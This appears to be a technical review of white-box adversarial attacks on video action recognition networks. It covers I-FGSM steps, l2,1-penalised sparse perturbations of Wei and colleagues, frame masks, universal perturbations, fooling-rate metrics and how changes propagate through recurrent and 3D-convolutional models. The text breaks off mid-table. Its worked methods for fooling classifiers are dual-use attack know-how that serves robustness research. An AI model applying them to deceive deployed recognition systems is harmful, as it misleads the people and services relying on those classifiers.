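# Sparse, key-frame and flickering adversarial perturbations against video action recognition

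## How action recognition models read a clip, and what a white-box attack does

Action recognition is the task of identifying what people do in a video, such as juggling balls, ironing or arranging flowers. It is done with neural networks trained on many thousands of labelled examples. An attacker can compute a small change to the video that a viewer may hardly notice but that makes the network classify it as a different action. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers had studied adversarial perturbations of still images since 2013, and from 2018 they extended the work to video, where an attacker can choose which moments to change as well as how. Some attacks alter only a few frames or a few pixels, and others shift the overall colour of each frame so that the picture flickers. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and concern the classifiers of those years.

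### From many frames to one label

An action recognition model takes in a clip with a fixed number of frames, T, stored as a tensor (an array of numbers) of T frames by height by width by three colour channels. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, write the model as F(X) = y, where X is the clip and y contains a probability for each action on a fixed list. The model's answer is the action with the highest probability, so it still gives one of the listed actions when a clip shows something else. In the paper's main experiments, a clip has 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, about 13.5 million numbers, and the list has 400 actions.

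Models differ in how they combine a clip's T frames into one prediction. This matters to an attacker because a change to one frame can affect the prediction only through the layers that combine that frame with the others.

The simplest design runs an image network on every frame separately and averages the results. Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, call their version f-R2D. Nothing in it connects one frame to another until a pooling layer at the top, so shuffling the frames would leave its output unchanged. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, point out that such a model cannot in principle distinguish opening a door from closing it. In practice, a single frame is often enough to identify the action. Tran and colleagues note that on Sports-1M, a collection of sports videos, an image network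 that worked frame by frame came surprisingly close to the best results of the time.

A second design puts a recurrent network on top of the image network. One example is LRCN, from *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014). At time step t, the recurrent part combines the features of the current frame, xₜ, with the hidden state from the previous step, hₜ₋₁. In a plain recurrent network, hₜ = g(A·xₜ + B·hₜ₋₁ + b), where A and B are weight matrices, b is a constant offset and g is a function that squashes its input into a narrow range. The output at t therefore depends only on frames up to t. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, so LRCN uses long short-term memory (LSTM) units. These add a memory cell and gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content stays and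 how much new content enters. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant. LRCN predicts an action at each of the 16 frames of a clip and averages the probabilities. When Carreira and Zisserman rebuilt the design for comparison, they used only the output at the last frame.

Other networks use 3D convolution. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides over an image; a 3D filter also extends over several frames and slides along the time axis. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) introduced C3D, which takes 16-frame clips and stacks eight layers of filters that each cover 3 by 3 points in 3 consecutive time steps. With every layer, more of the original frames contribute to each value. Carreira and Zisserman built I3D by "inflating" a trained image network: they repeated each square filter N times along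 the time axis and divided its weights by N, so that a still picture repeated as a video produces the same response as the picture alone. Later designs split the 3D filter into parts that need less computation or are easier to train. R(2+1)D, also from the 2017 paper by Tran and colleagues, applies a filter over space and then a filter over time. *Video Classification with Channel-Separated Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes ir-CSN, in which some layers mix the feature channels at a single point and others filter each channel separately over space and time. Many of these networks also shorten the time axis, because some layers move by more than one time step between outputs (the temporal stride).

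The last group processes the video in two forms at once. In the older two-stream method, one network takes a single colour frame and another takes a stack of ten optical-flow images, which record how far each point moves between neighbouring frames. The system then averages the two predictions. In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) replaced optical flow with ordinary frames, which the two pathways sample at different rates. In their example, the slow pathway takes every sixteenth frame from a stretch of 64 (4 frames) and the fast pathway takes every second (32 frames). To offset the extra frames, the fast pathway has an eighth as many channels. Side connections pass features from the fast pathway to the slow one at several depths. To label a whole video, Feichtenhofer and colleagues took ten clips from it, cropped each in three ways and averaged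 the thirty results. A perturbation computed for one clip would affect only part of that average.

### The datasets

Three collections of labelled video recur in this literature. UCF101 contains 27 hours of user-uploaded video covering 101 actions (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012, *UCF101*). It has 13,320 videos, according to *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018). HMDB-51 is smaller, with 6,849 clips from films and the web in 51 categories, according to Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page.

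Kinetics-400 is more than ten times the size of either. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes 400 actions with at least 400 clips each. Each clip lasts about ten seconds and comes from a different YouTube video. The reported total is about 260,000 videos in Tran and colleagues (2019), about 275,000 in Pony and colleagues, and around 300,000 in *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* (2018). The totals probably differ because the dataset is distributed as a list of YouTube addresses and time intervals, and some videos later become unavailable. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that the smallest of the 400 classes was down to 303 clips by 14 October 2020. Two papers that both report results on Kinetics-400 may therefore have used somewhat different videos.

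The models classified most videos correctly but still made many mistakes. On Kinetics-400, using colour frames alone, the recurrent model of Carreira and Zisserman classified 63.3% of test videos correctly and I3D 71.1%. The best SlowFast network reached 79.8%.

### Perturbations and gradients

The attacked clip is X + δ, where X is the original clip and δ, the perturbation, is a tensor of the same shape. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as a success. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows a clip of someone arranging flowers that a network labels "peeling apples" after the attack. The attack would have been targeted if the attacker had chosen "peeling apples" beforehand and counted only that label as a success. Targeted attacks are harder because only one of the 399 wrong labels counts. In both cases δ has to stay small, because otherwise the attacker could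 replace the clip with a different video.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit videos and observe the model's outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption. It helps researchers learn where a model is weak, but white-box results are much less informative about what an outsider could do to a running service.

White-box access gives the attacker gradients. Training uses a loss J(X, y), where y now stands for the correct label, and the loss is large when the network assigns that label a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower J, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the clip's pixels to raise it. The gradient of J with respect to the clip contains one number for each colour value of each pixel, which is the rate at which J changes as that value increases.

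Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images in 2014. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient and moves every colour value by the same amount ε, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative. The attacker can ignore the sizes of these numbers because, if the only rule is that no value may change by more than ε, changing every value by the full ε raises J the most, as long as J is roughly linear over so short a distance. Each change has almost no effect by itself, but the effects add up over the millions of values in a clip.

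Kurakin and colleagues later replaced the single step with N smaller ones and recomputed the gradient before each. This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. Hwang and colleagues apply it to one frame of a clip. If X₀ is the original frame and Xₙ the frame after n steps, then each step consists of two operations:

Y = clip(Xₙ + (ε/N) · sign(gradient of J at Xₙ), 0, 255)

Xₙ₊₁ = X₀ + clip(Y − X₀, −ε, ε)

The operation clip(v, a, b) replaces values of v below a with a and values above b with b, and is unrelated to video clips. The first line keeps the values between 0 and 255, the scale on which computers store brightness, and the second keeps them within ε of their original values.

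The example in this table uses a single pixel with red 120, green 253 and blue 60, a limit of ε = 8 and N = 2 steps, so each step moves a value by 4. The gradient signs are invented.

| Colour | Start | Sign, step 1 | After step 1 | Sign, step 2 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 120 | + | 124 | + | 128 |
| Green | 253 | + | 255 (257, cut) | + | 255 (259, cut) |
| Blue | 60 | − | 56 | + | 60 |

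Red has changed by the full 8 allowed. Green rose by only 2 because it reached the top of the scale. Blue is back at its starting value because its gradient changed sign once the other values had moved; a single FGSM step of 8 would have left it at 52. The ±8 limit had no effect here, and it never will with N steps of ε/N, because they add up to at most ε. The limit matters when the attacker takes larger steps, as is usual in projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM that commonly starts from a random point within the limit.

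Hwang and colleagues used 30 steps and limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, or between 0.8% and 6.3% of the full range. Pony and colleagues state their limits as percentages of that range. Their 10% corresponds to 25.5 grey levels, well above the largest limit Hwang and colleagues used.

Some attacks have no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Wei and colleagues minimise λ‖E‖ − ℓ, where E is the perturbation, ‖E‖ is a measure of its size, ℓ is the loss and λ is a constant that sets how heavily the size is penalised. Their preferred measure is the ℓ2,1 norm, which adds up the size of the perturbation in each frame. They report the mean absolute perturbation (MAP), which is the average change per pixel. A MAP value is not interchangeable with an ε, because a perturbation with a tiny average can still change a few pixels a great deal.

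### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its fooling rate, the share of attacked clips that the model misclassifies. They usually count only clips that the model classified correctly before the attack. Hwang and colleagues start from correctly classified clips, and Pony and colleagues discard videos that the network had already misclassified. If a model classifies 750 of 1,000 clips correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those, the fooling rate is 80%. Counting all 1,000 clips would raise the rate to 85% if the 250 clips that were wrong from the start stayed wrong.

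A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker computes once and adds to many clips, including clips not used to compute it. Hwang and colleagues compute one with almost the same update rule as for single clips, but they average the gradient over 100 to 1,500 videos before taking the sign. Universal perturbations need a larger limit, so they raised it to 32, 48 and 64 grey levels, at least four times the single-clip limit at each end of the range. Wei and colleagues tested a universal perturbation on UCF101, where it fooled the network on all of the training videos and 95.2% of the unseen test videos.

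A perturbation transfers if it is computed with the gradients of one network and also fools another. The attacker then needs white-box access only to the first network. Wei and colleagues computed perturbations on a network with an LSTM and got fooling rates of 97.1% on a version with a GRU and 76.8% on a version with plain averaging. These networks differed only in what sat on top of the image network, so this was a fairly mild test compared with transfer between models that have little in common.

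### Must every frame change?

The method so far doesn't depend on time, so an attacker could treat the clip as one large picture and perturb all of it. In 2018, Wei and colleagues asked whether perturbing every frame is necessary. A perturbation confined to a few frames takes less computation and gives a viewer less to notice.

How many frames an attacker has to change depends on how the model combines them. Suppose a network classifies each of 40 frames separately and averages the probabilities. Changing one frame can lower the average for the correct action by at most 1/40 and raise the average for a rival by at most 1/40, so it can change the answer only if the two averages were already within 0.05 of each other. This limit does not apply to a recurrent network or a 3D convolution, where frames influence one another before the averaging.

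## Temporal sparsity: changing few frames by design

An attacker who wants to leave most of a clip untouched must choose which frames to change. Wei and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. They penalised every changed frame, so that the optimisation would leave most frames unchanged, and they also used a mask of zeros and ones to fix in advance which frames could change. They mainly attacked networks with a recurrent layer on top of an image network.

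In their March 2018 preprint, Xingxing Wei and colleagues claimed to be the first to explore adversarial examples for video. In the 2019 AAAI version, they claim only the first white-box attack on video, and they cite Hosseini and colleagues, who in 2017 had fooled Google's video-labelling service by inserting images into videos. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristic Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, repeat the white-box claim. Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, call the 2018 method the first to compute sparse perturbations for video recognition. Neither endorsement is independent, because Xingxing Wei co-authored both 2020 papers.

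### The objective

With the ℓ2,1 norm as the measure of size, the quantity that the attacker minimises becomes:

λ‖E‖₂,₁ − ℓ(y, F(X + E))

As before, E is the perturbation, ℓ the loss and λ the weight of the penalty. The norm is the sum of the lengths of the perturbations in the T frames:

‖E‖₂,₁ = ‖E₁‖ + ‖E₂‖ + … + ‖E_T‖

The length of one frame's perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing each by one grey level gives a length of about 388. An unchanged frame has length zero and adds nothing to the penalty. The AAAI version uses the ℓ2,1 norm in the formula, while the preprint uses a general norm ‖E‖ₚ in the formula and specifies ℓ2,1 in the text that follows.

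Wei and colleagues use the loss ℓ = log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The second part of the objective is −log(1 − p), which is 4.6 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. Nearly all of the reduction in this term comes from lowering p to the point where another label can become the top prediction.

They call log(1 − p) cross-entropy, although the name usually means −log p. With −log p, the second part of the objective would become log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the attacker would gain as much by lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 as from 0.1 to 0.01. With log(1 − p), the loss has little influence once the model is clearly wrong, and the rest of the optimisation mostly shortens the perturbation.

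The form of the objective came from attacks on images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, had minimised λ times the distance between the original and adversarial images, minus the same loss. They started from the original image and used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each number separately. Adam found an adversarial image close by even with λ = 0, so they dropped the penalty. In the video attack, the penalty has to influence which frames the perturbation occupies as well as keep it small.

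### Why a sum of lengths empties whole frames

The alternative is the ordinary ℓ2 norm, which treats the clip as one long list of numbers. It equals the root of the sum of the squared frame lengths. Three perturbations show how the two norms differ:

| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | ℓ2,1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One frame of length 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Four frames of length 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Four frames of length 1 | 2 | 4 |

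Perturbing one frame by length 4 or four frames by length 2 each gives the same ℓ2 norm, 4, but the ℓ2,1 norm is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. If the attacker instead divides a total length of 4 equally among four frames, the ℓ2 norm falls to 2 and the ℓ2,1 norm stays at 4. An ℓ2 penalty therefore favors spreading a fixed total length over more frames, while an ℓ2,1 penalty does not.

The same difference determines whether a clean frame stays clean. Suppose the perturbation so far has an ℓ2 norm of 4, and the attacker adds a change of length 0.1 to a clean frame. The ℓ2 norm rises from 4 to √16.01, or by about 0.00125. The ℓ2,1 norm rises by the full 0.1, which is 80 times as much. For small changes, the increase in the ℓ2 norm is roughly proportional to the square of the change's length, while the benefit to the attack is roughly proportional to the length itself. A short enough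 change is therefore always worth adding under an ℓ2 penalty, provided the frame has any influence on the loss.

An ℓ2,1 penalty leaves a frame unperturbed unless changing it would raise the loss enough. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to frame t. A small change of length r in the best direction raises the loss by about r‖gₜ‖ and adds λr to the penalty, so it helps the attacker only if ‖gₜ‖ is greater than λ. If λ exceeds the gradient length of every frame, changing nothing is at least locally optimal, and the attack fails. If λ is very small, almost every frame is perturbed. Wei and colleagues tuned λ on their training videos.

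*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) covers the general case, where the groups can be any division of the variables. The norm acts as an ℓ1 norm, a sum of absolute values, on the ℓ2 norms of the groups, so it pushes whole groups to zero. Within a group it acts only as an ℓ2 norm, which does not push individual variables to zero. For video, the penalty therefore removes the perturbation from whole frames but not from individual pixels in the frames that stay perturbed.

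### The shrinkage rule

Optimisation methods for this kind of penalty can make a frame exactly zero. They alternate between two operations. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the loss, which turns the perturbation of frame t into some Uₜ. The second is a correction for the penalty:

Eₜ = max(0, 1 − τ/‖Uₜ‖) · Uₜ

The threshold τ is the step size times λ. If Uₜ is longer than τ, the rule shortens it by τ and keeps its direction. If it is shorter than τ, the rule sets every value in the frame to zero.

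The correction minimises ½‖Uₜ − Eₜ‖² + τ‖Eₜ‖, a compromise between keeping Eₜ close to Uₜ and keeping it short. Among all candidates of a given length r, the closest to Uₜ points in the same direction as Uₜ, which leaves only r to find. The expression becomes ½(‖Uₜ‖ − r)² + τr, which is smallest at r = ‖Uₜ‖ − τ. A length cannot be negative, so when ‖Uₜ‖ is below τ the minimum is at r = 0. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) derives the rule through the same reduction to a single number and calls it block soft-thresholding.

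Suppose four frames have perturbations of lengths 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.5 after the gradient step, and the threshold is 1. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty has a rule of the same form, but it treats the whole clip as one group of length 4.57 and multiplies every frame's perturbation by 0.78. Bach and colleagues show that a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm also scales all the perturbations by a single factor, which is 1/2 here in their convention.

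| Length before the correction | After, ℓ2,1 penalty | After, ℓ2 penalty | After, squared ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.12 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

### What Adam does instead

Wei and colleagues instead used Adam to optimize the whole objective, including the penalty. They write that the perturbation converges to a sparse result, but gradient methods of this kind do not guarantee exact zeros. Bach and colleagues warn that the solutions from such methods are usually not sparse. Deleu and Bengio (2021), in *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning*, make the same point about training networks, where users often have to delete the groups with small values afterwards.

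The reason is that the gradient of the length ‖Eₜ‖ is Eₜ/‖Eₜ‖ for any non-zero Eₜ. This gradient has length 1 however short Eₜ is, so the pull toward zero does not weaken as Eₜ shrinks. In plain gradient descent on the penalty alone, a step of 0.2 shortens an Eₜ of length 0.3 to 0.1. The next step overshoots zero and leaves a length of 0.1 in the opposite direction, and Eₜ then flips back and forth. The shrinkage rule would shorten Eₜ to 0.1 and then to zero. Adam's steps vary in size, but nothing in Adam makes Eₜ stop at exactly zero either.

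At zero, the formula becomes 0/0. Wei and colleagues found that starting from a perturbation of zeros produced invalid numbers, so they started from 0.0001. Bach and colleagues describe the slope of the length at zero as the set of all vectors of length 1 or less. Under the shrinkage rule, a frame's perturbation stays at zero if one of these vectors can balance the slope of the loss.

Applying the shrinkage rule to the penalty takes extra work with Adam, because Adam gives every value its own step size. Deleu and Bengio show that the short formula above then no longer holds in general, and they replace it with an equation that must be solved numerically for each group. They used this method to remove unneeded parts of neural networks, but the same mathematics applies to frames.

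Wei and colleagues show results that fit this description. After the attack, the network labels a clip of a crawling baby "playing basketball". The perturbation shrinks over the clip and is almost zero in the final 20 frames. A viewer cannot tell almost zero from zero, and rounding to whole grey levels would erase any change smaller than half a level. However, anyone counting the clean frames has to choose a cut-off or force the small values to zero.

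### Universal, masked and targeted forms

For a universal perturbation, Wei and colleagues average the loss over N training videos:

λ‖E‖₂,₁ − (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, F(Xᵢ + E))

The universal perturbation changes the same frames in every video, regardless of what happens in them. Whether a frame stays unchanged depends on the gradient at its position, averaged across videos. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so a frame can matter in each individual video and still stay unchanged.

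The penalty does not let the attacker choose the number of changed frames in advance. For that, Wei and colleagues add a temporal mask M, a tensor of the same shape as the clip. It contains only ones in the frames that may change and only zeros in the K frames that must stay clean. Multiplying M and E value by value removes the perturbation from the clean frames:

λ‖M·E‖₂,₁ − (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, F(Xᵢ + M·E))

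With a mask of ones everywhere, this is the universal form, and with N = 1 it is the attack on a single clip.

In the targeted form, the attacker adds the loss for the chosen label yᵢ* instead of subtracting the loss for the correct one:

λ‖M·E‖₂,₁ + (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ*, F(Xᵢ + M·E))

The signs are consistent, since log(1 − p*) falls as p*, the probability of the chosen label, rises. But log(1 − p*) guides the optimisation poorly at the start, when p* is tiny. Raising p* from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers log(1 − p*) by only 0.009, but lowers the usual cross-entropy, −log p*, by 2.3. Liu and colleagues switched to the usual cross-entropy for their targeted attacks on images. Wei and colleagues print a single formula for the loss and don't say whether they switched too.

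With a mask, the attacker has to choose the frames, because the optimisation no longer searches among the possible sets (about 77 million for 8 frames out of 40). Wei and colleagues mostly permitted changes in the first frames of the clip. In the AAAI version they added masks with randomly chosen frames and showed four clips, with different numbers of permitted frames, in which the attack still succeeded. These examples show that the permitted frames need not be first or adjacent, but four are too few to show that the choice of frames makes no difference.

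Later attackers kept the mask and looked for better ways to fill it in. Yan and colleagues trained a separate network to select the frames. *FMM-Attack* (2024), an attack on video-language models, uses a mask that permits changes only in the K frames with the most movement. (K counts the changed frames there and the clean frames in Wei and colleagues' formula.)

### How much of the result is due to the penalty

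Several of Wei and colleagues' main results do not depend on the ℓ2,1 norm, which they describe as central to their method. They report in the abstract that changing one frame out of 40 gave a fooling rate of 59.7%. In that attack, a mask restricted the perturbation to the chosen frame. The ℓ2,1 norm adds up the ℓ2 norms of the perturbations to each frame, so with only one frame it equals the ℓ2 norm, and an ordinary ℓ2 penalty would have given the same attack.

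When more frames may be perturbed, the ℓ2,1 penalty can even be a disadvantage. In one variant, Wei and colleagues compute a perturbation on the first frames alone and put the altered frames back into the full clip. They use the ℓ2 norm because the ℓ2,1 norm would remove the perturbation from some of the frames that have to affect the rest. In their comparison, the ℓ2 version fooled the network more often. The previous section's fooling rates for transfer between recurrent networks come from this variant, with an ℓ2 penalty on the first 20 frames.

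The saving in computation also comes from limiting the frames beforehand. One optimisation step took 2.85 seconds with all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds with a single frame. An attacker who relies on the ℓ2,1 penalty alone has to compute the gradient for every frame, including those that end up unperturbed. Wei and colleagues used the penalty more for exploration, to see which frames the optimisation would leave nearly clean without a preset mask, and chose their masks accordingly.

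### What papers count as sparse

Wei and colleagues measure sparsity by the share of the clip left clean. If K of its T frames are clean, the sparsity is S = K/T. Changing 8 of 40 frames gives an S of 80%. The mask determines K, so frames where the penalty reduces the perturbation to almost nothing do not raise S. Their results include one with S at 0%, where the mask permitted changes in all 40 frames.

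"Sparse" can describe a perturbation that a penalty has concentrated in a few frames or that a mask has confined to them. It can also describe a perturbation that changes few pixels within a frame, which requires a different penalty or a mask over pixels. A perturbation with an S of 97.5% may still change every pixel of the one frame it changes. Yan and colleagues call an attack dense if it changes every frame and sparse if it first selects key frames and then perturbs them. An attack that uses the ℓ2,1 penalty fits neither description well, because it selects the frames and computes their changes in the same optimisation.

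Papers also define the sparsity score differently. Wei, Chen and colleagues, who mask both frames and regions within frames, define S as the share of unchanged pixels in the whole video. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) defines sparsity as the share of changed frames in the stack that the network receives, so a lower number means a sparser perturbation. The table applies the three definitions to two perturbations of a 40-frame clip.

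| Source | Share that counts as sparsity | 8 frames changed completely | A fifth of the pixels changed in all 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Clean frames | 80% | 0% |
| Wei, Chen and colleagues | Clean pixels | 80% | 80% |
| *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* | Changed frames | 20% | 100% |

*Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) measures sparsity by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, rather than by the share of the video that is changed. By that measure, halving every change makes a perturbation sparser even though it still changes the same pixels.

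### What the mean absolute perturbation averages

MAP, the average change per pixel, has similar problems. Wei and colleagues define it as (1/N) Σᵢ |rᵢ|, where N is now the number of pixels and rᵢ contains the three colour changes of pixel i. They do not say how |rᵢ| combines these three numbers into one. If a pixel's red changes by 3, its green by 4 and its blue not at all, |rᵢ| could be 5 (the Euclidean length), 7 (the sum) or about 2.3 (the average).

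It matters more whether N counts the pixels of the whole clip or only those of the changed frames. Wei and colleagues report a MAP of 0.07 when all 40 frames may change and 1.93 when only one may. If 1.93 were an average over the whole clip, the pixels of the one changed frame would change by about 77 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. A viewer would easily see that, yet Wei and colleagues print such frames and describe the change as imperceptible. The average therefore probably covers only the changed frame. Over the whole clip it would then be about 0.05, less than the 0.07 when all frames may change. Confining the attack to one frame thus made the average change over the whole clip about 28 times as large if N counts all the clip's pixels, but about a third smaller if N counts only those of the changed frame.

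Wei, Chen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting both averages, MAP for the whole video and MAP* for the masked region. The two can move in opposite directions. In a test with 30 videos and the C3D network, limiting changes to the most conspicuous fifth of each selected frame, rather than allowing them anywhere in it, lowered MAP from 3.69 to 1.59 but raised MAP* from 3.97 to 8.72. The perturbation was smaller overall but much stronger where it occurred, and the fooling rate fell from 100% to 90%.

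*DeepSAVA* is the name of an attack in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021), which reports an "average absolute perturbation" (AAP). Despite its name, AAP is not an average change per pixel. It combines the distance between the clean and the attacked video with the fooling rate f:

AAP = (average distance in successful attacks) · f + (largest permitted distance) · (1 − f)

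Each failure therefore counts as if it had used the largest permitted distance. If successful perturbations have an average distance of 0.04, the limit is 0.1 and the fooling rate is 60%, AAP is 0.064. Raising the fooling rate to 90% with the same average distance would lower AAP to 0.046.

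## Propagation: how a change in one frame affects the rest

When Wei and colleagues changed only the first frames of a clip, the network often gave the wrong label even though it still received many clean frames. They attribute this to propagation, the effect of a change in one frame on what the model computes for other frames. But a few altered frames can also change the label by shifting an average, without affecting what the model computes for the other frames. Several published results fit both explanations.

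### Propagation and averaging

Suppose a model computes a vector zₛ for each time step s and gets the clip's label from the average of these vectors. Suppose also that an attacker changes only frame t. For any other time step s, the propagation from t to s is zₛ for the attacked clip minus zₛ for the clean clip. If the model processes every frame separately, this difference is zero, and the attack can affect the average only through zₜ.

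Averaging the per-frame predictions can be enough on its own to change a clip's label when the attacker changes many frames. Suppose a frame-by-frame network gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and a rival label 0.05 in every frame of a 40-frame clip. The attacker changes 20 frames, shifting these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.95 in those frames. The averages become 0.46 for the correct label and 0.50 for the rival, so the clip is misclassified, although the network's predictions for the 20 clean frames are unchanged. If the attacker changed only 8 frames, the averages would be 0.72 and 0.23, and the clip's label would stay correct.

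Some models average features or raw scores before turning them into probabilities, and those numbers may have no fixed maximum. If the correct label leads by 5 points in each of 39 frames, a single altered frame in which it trails by more than 195 points outweighs the other 39. A successful one-frame attack is weak evidence of propagation unless we know what the model averages.

### Recurrent networks carry a change forward

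The hidden state of a plain recurrent network is again hₜ = g(A·xₜ + B·hₜ₋₁ + b). Suppose an attacker changes frame k and leaves all later frames clean. If the features of frame k change by a small amount Δ, the hidden state at that step changes by about Dₖ·A·Δ, where Dₖ is a diagonal matrix that contains the slopes of g at step k. At step k+1 the features are the same as in the clean clip, so the change can arrive only through hₖ, which B multiplies and g squashes again. Repeating this up to the last step, T, gives:

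change in h_T ≈ (D_T·B) · (D_T₋₁·B) · … · (Dₖ₊₁·B) · Dₖ·A·Δ

Each of the T − k brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which the numbers in one hidden state change with those in the previous one. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the same kind of product to explain why recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant events. If no bracket can stretch a vector by more than a factor η, the whole product can stretch it by at most η to the power T − k. When η is below 1, the effect of the early change fades exponentially as T − k grows.

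Small differences in how much of a change survives each step compound over a clip. If 90% survives each step, 12% (0.9²⁰) is left after 20 steps, compared with 82% if 99% survives. After the 39 steps from the first frame of a 40-frame clip to the last, 1.6% and 68% are left.

Plain recurrent networks tend to lose the change because of the squashing function. The slope of the sigmoid, which squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, is never more than 1/4, so B has to stretch a change at least fourfold to keep it the same size. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent can reach 1, but only near zero. The same matrices also determine the attacker's gradient. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as central to how the state develops forward in time and how gradients flow backward. When an early frame has little effect on the last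 output, that output also gives the attacker little information about how to change the frame.

The product describes only small changes. Pascanu and colleagues also treat the network as a dynamical system whose state tends to settle toward one of several resting points, called attractors. Even a tiny change can cause a difference that grows and persists if it pushes the state across the boundary between two attractors. New frames can push the state back, though, so a long run of clean frames may still undo the attack.

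### Why gates retain more

An LSTM has a separate memory cell, which Donahue and colleagues update by this rule (with nₜ for the new content):

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ nₜ

The sign ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate fₜ scales the old content, and the input gate iₜ scales the new. With the gates held fixed, a change in cₜ₋₁ is multiplied only by fₜ on its way to cₜ, without passing through a weight matrix or a squashing function. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 therefore preserves 82% of the change over 20 steps.

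A GRU has no separate cell, but it also keeps part of the old state by direct multiplication: hₜ = (1 − uₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ ⊙ nₜ, where uₜ is its update gate. When uₜ is 0.01, the GRU again multiplies the old state by 0.99.

The gates allow long retention but do not guarantee it. The network computes them from the current frame and the previous hidden state, so a later frame can set the forget gate fₜ close to zero and erase what the cell state retained from an earlier frame. An attacker's change can also alter the gates, an effect that the simple multiplication does not include.

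Retention matters even more when the network averages over time. In the AAAI version of their paper, Wei and colleagues get the final label by average pooling after the recurrent layer, so a change in the first frame can affect all 40 averaged outputs, while a change in the last frame can affect only one. The table simplifies the state to a single number. Each entry shows how much the average over 40 steps changes when a change of size 1 enters at one frame and a fixed share of it survives each step.

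| Share that survives each step | Change at frame 1 | Change at frame 21 | Change at frame 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frames processed separately) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.246 | 0.220 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.828 | 0.455 | 0.025 |

With a retention of 0.99, changing the first frame has 33 times the effect of changing the last. An ℓ2,1 penalty is the same for a perturbation of a given ℓ2 norm in any frame, so the optimisation should concentrate the perturbation early in the clip and leave the late frames nearly clean. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in both single-clip and universal perturbations, and the perturbation size also fell over the clip with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty.

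The decline is indirect evidence of propagation. In a network that averages separate frames, there would be little reason for a universal perturbation to be concentrated in early positions rather than late ones. Wei and colleagues did not plot the curve for such a network, which would have been a simple control. They also write that perturbations propagate well "under the ℓ2,1 constraint", but the penalty does not appear in the product of Jacobians. It influences where the attacker puts the perturbation, while the network's weights and the clip determine how far the effect travels.

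### 3D convolutions spread a change within a window

A 3D convolution has no hidden state. A changed frame affects every output whose filter covers it, and each further layer widens the range. The number of input frames that can influence one output is the temporal receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula that holds for each dimension separately, so it also works for time:

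r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the number of time steps that the filter in layer l covers and sₗ is that layer's temporal stride. For three layers with filters of length 3 and strides of 1, 2 and 2, the calculation is:

| Layer | Filter length − 1 | Product of earlier strides | Frames added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 · 2 = 2 | 4 |

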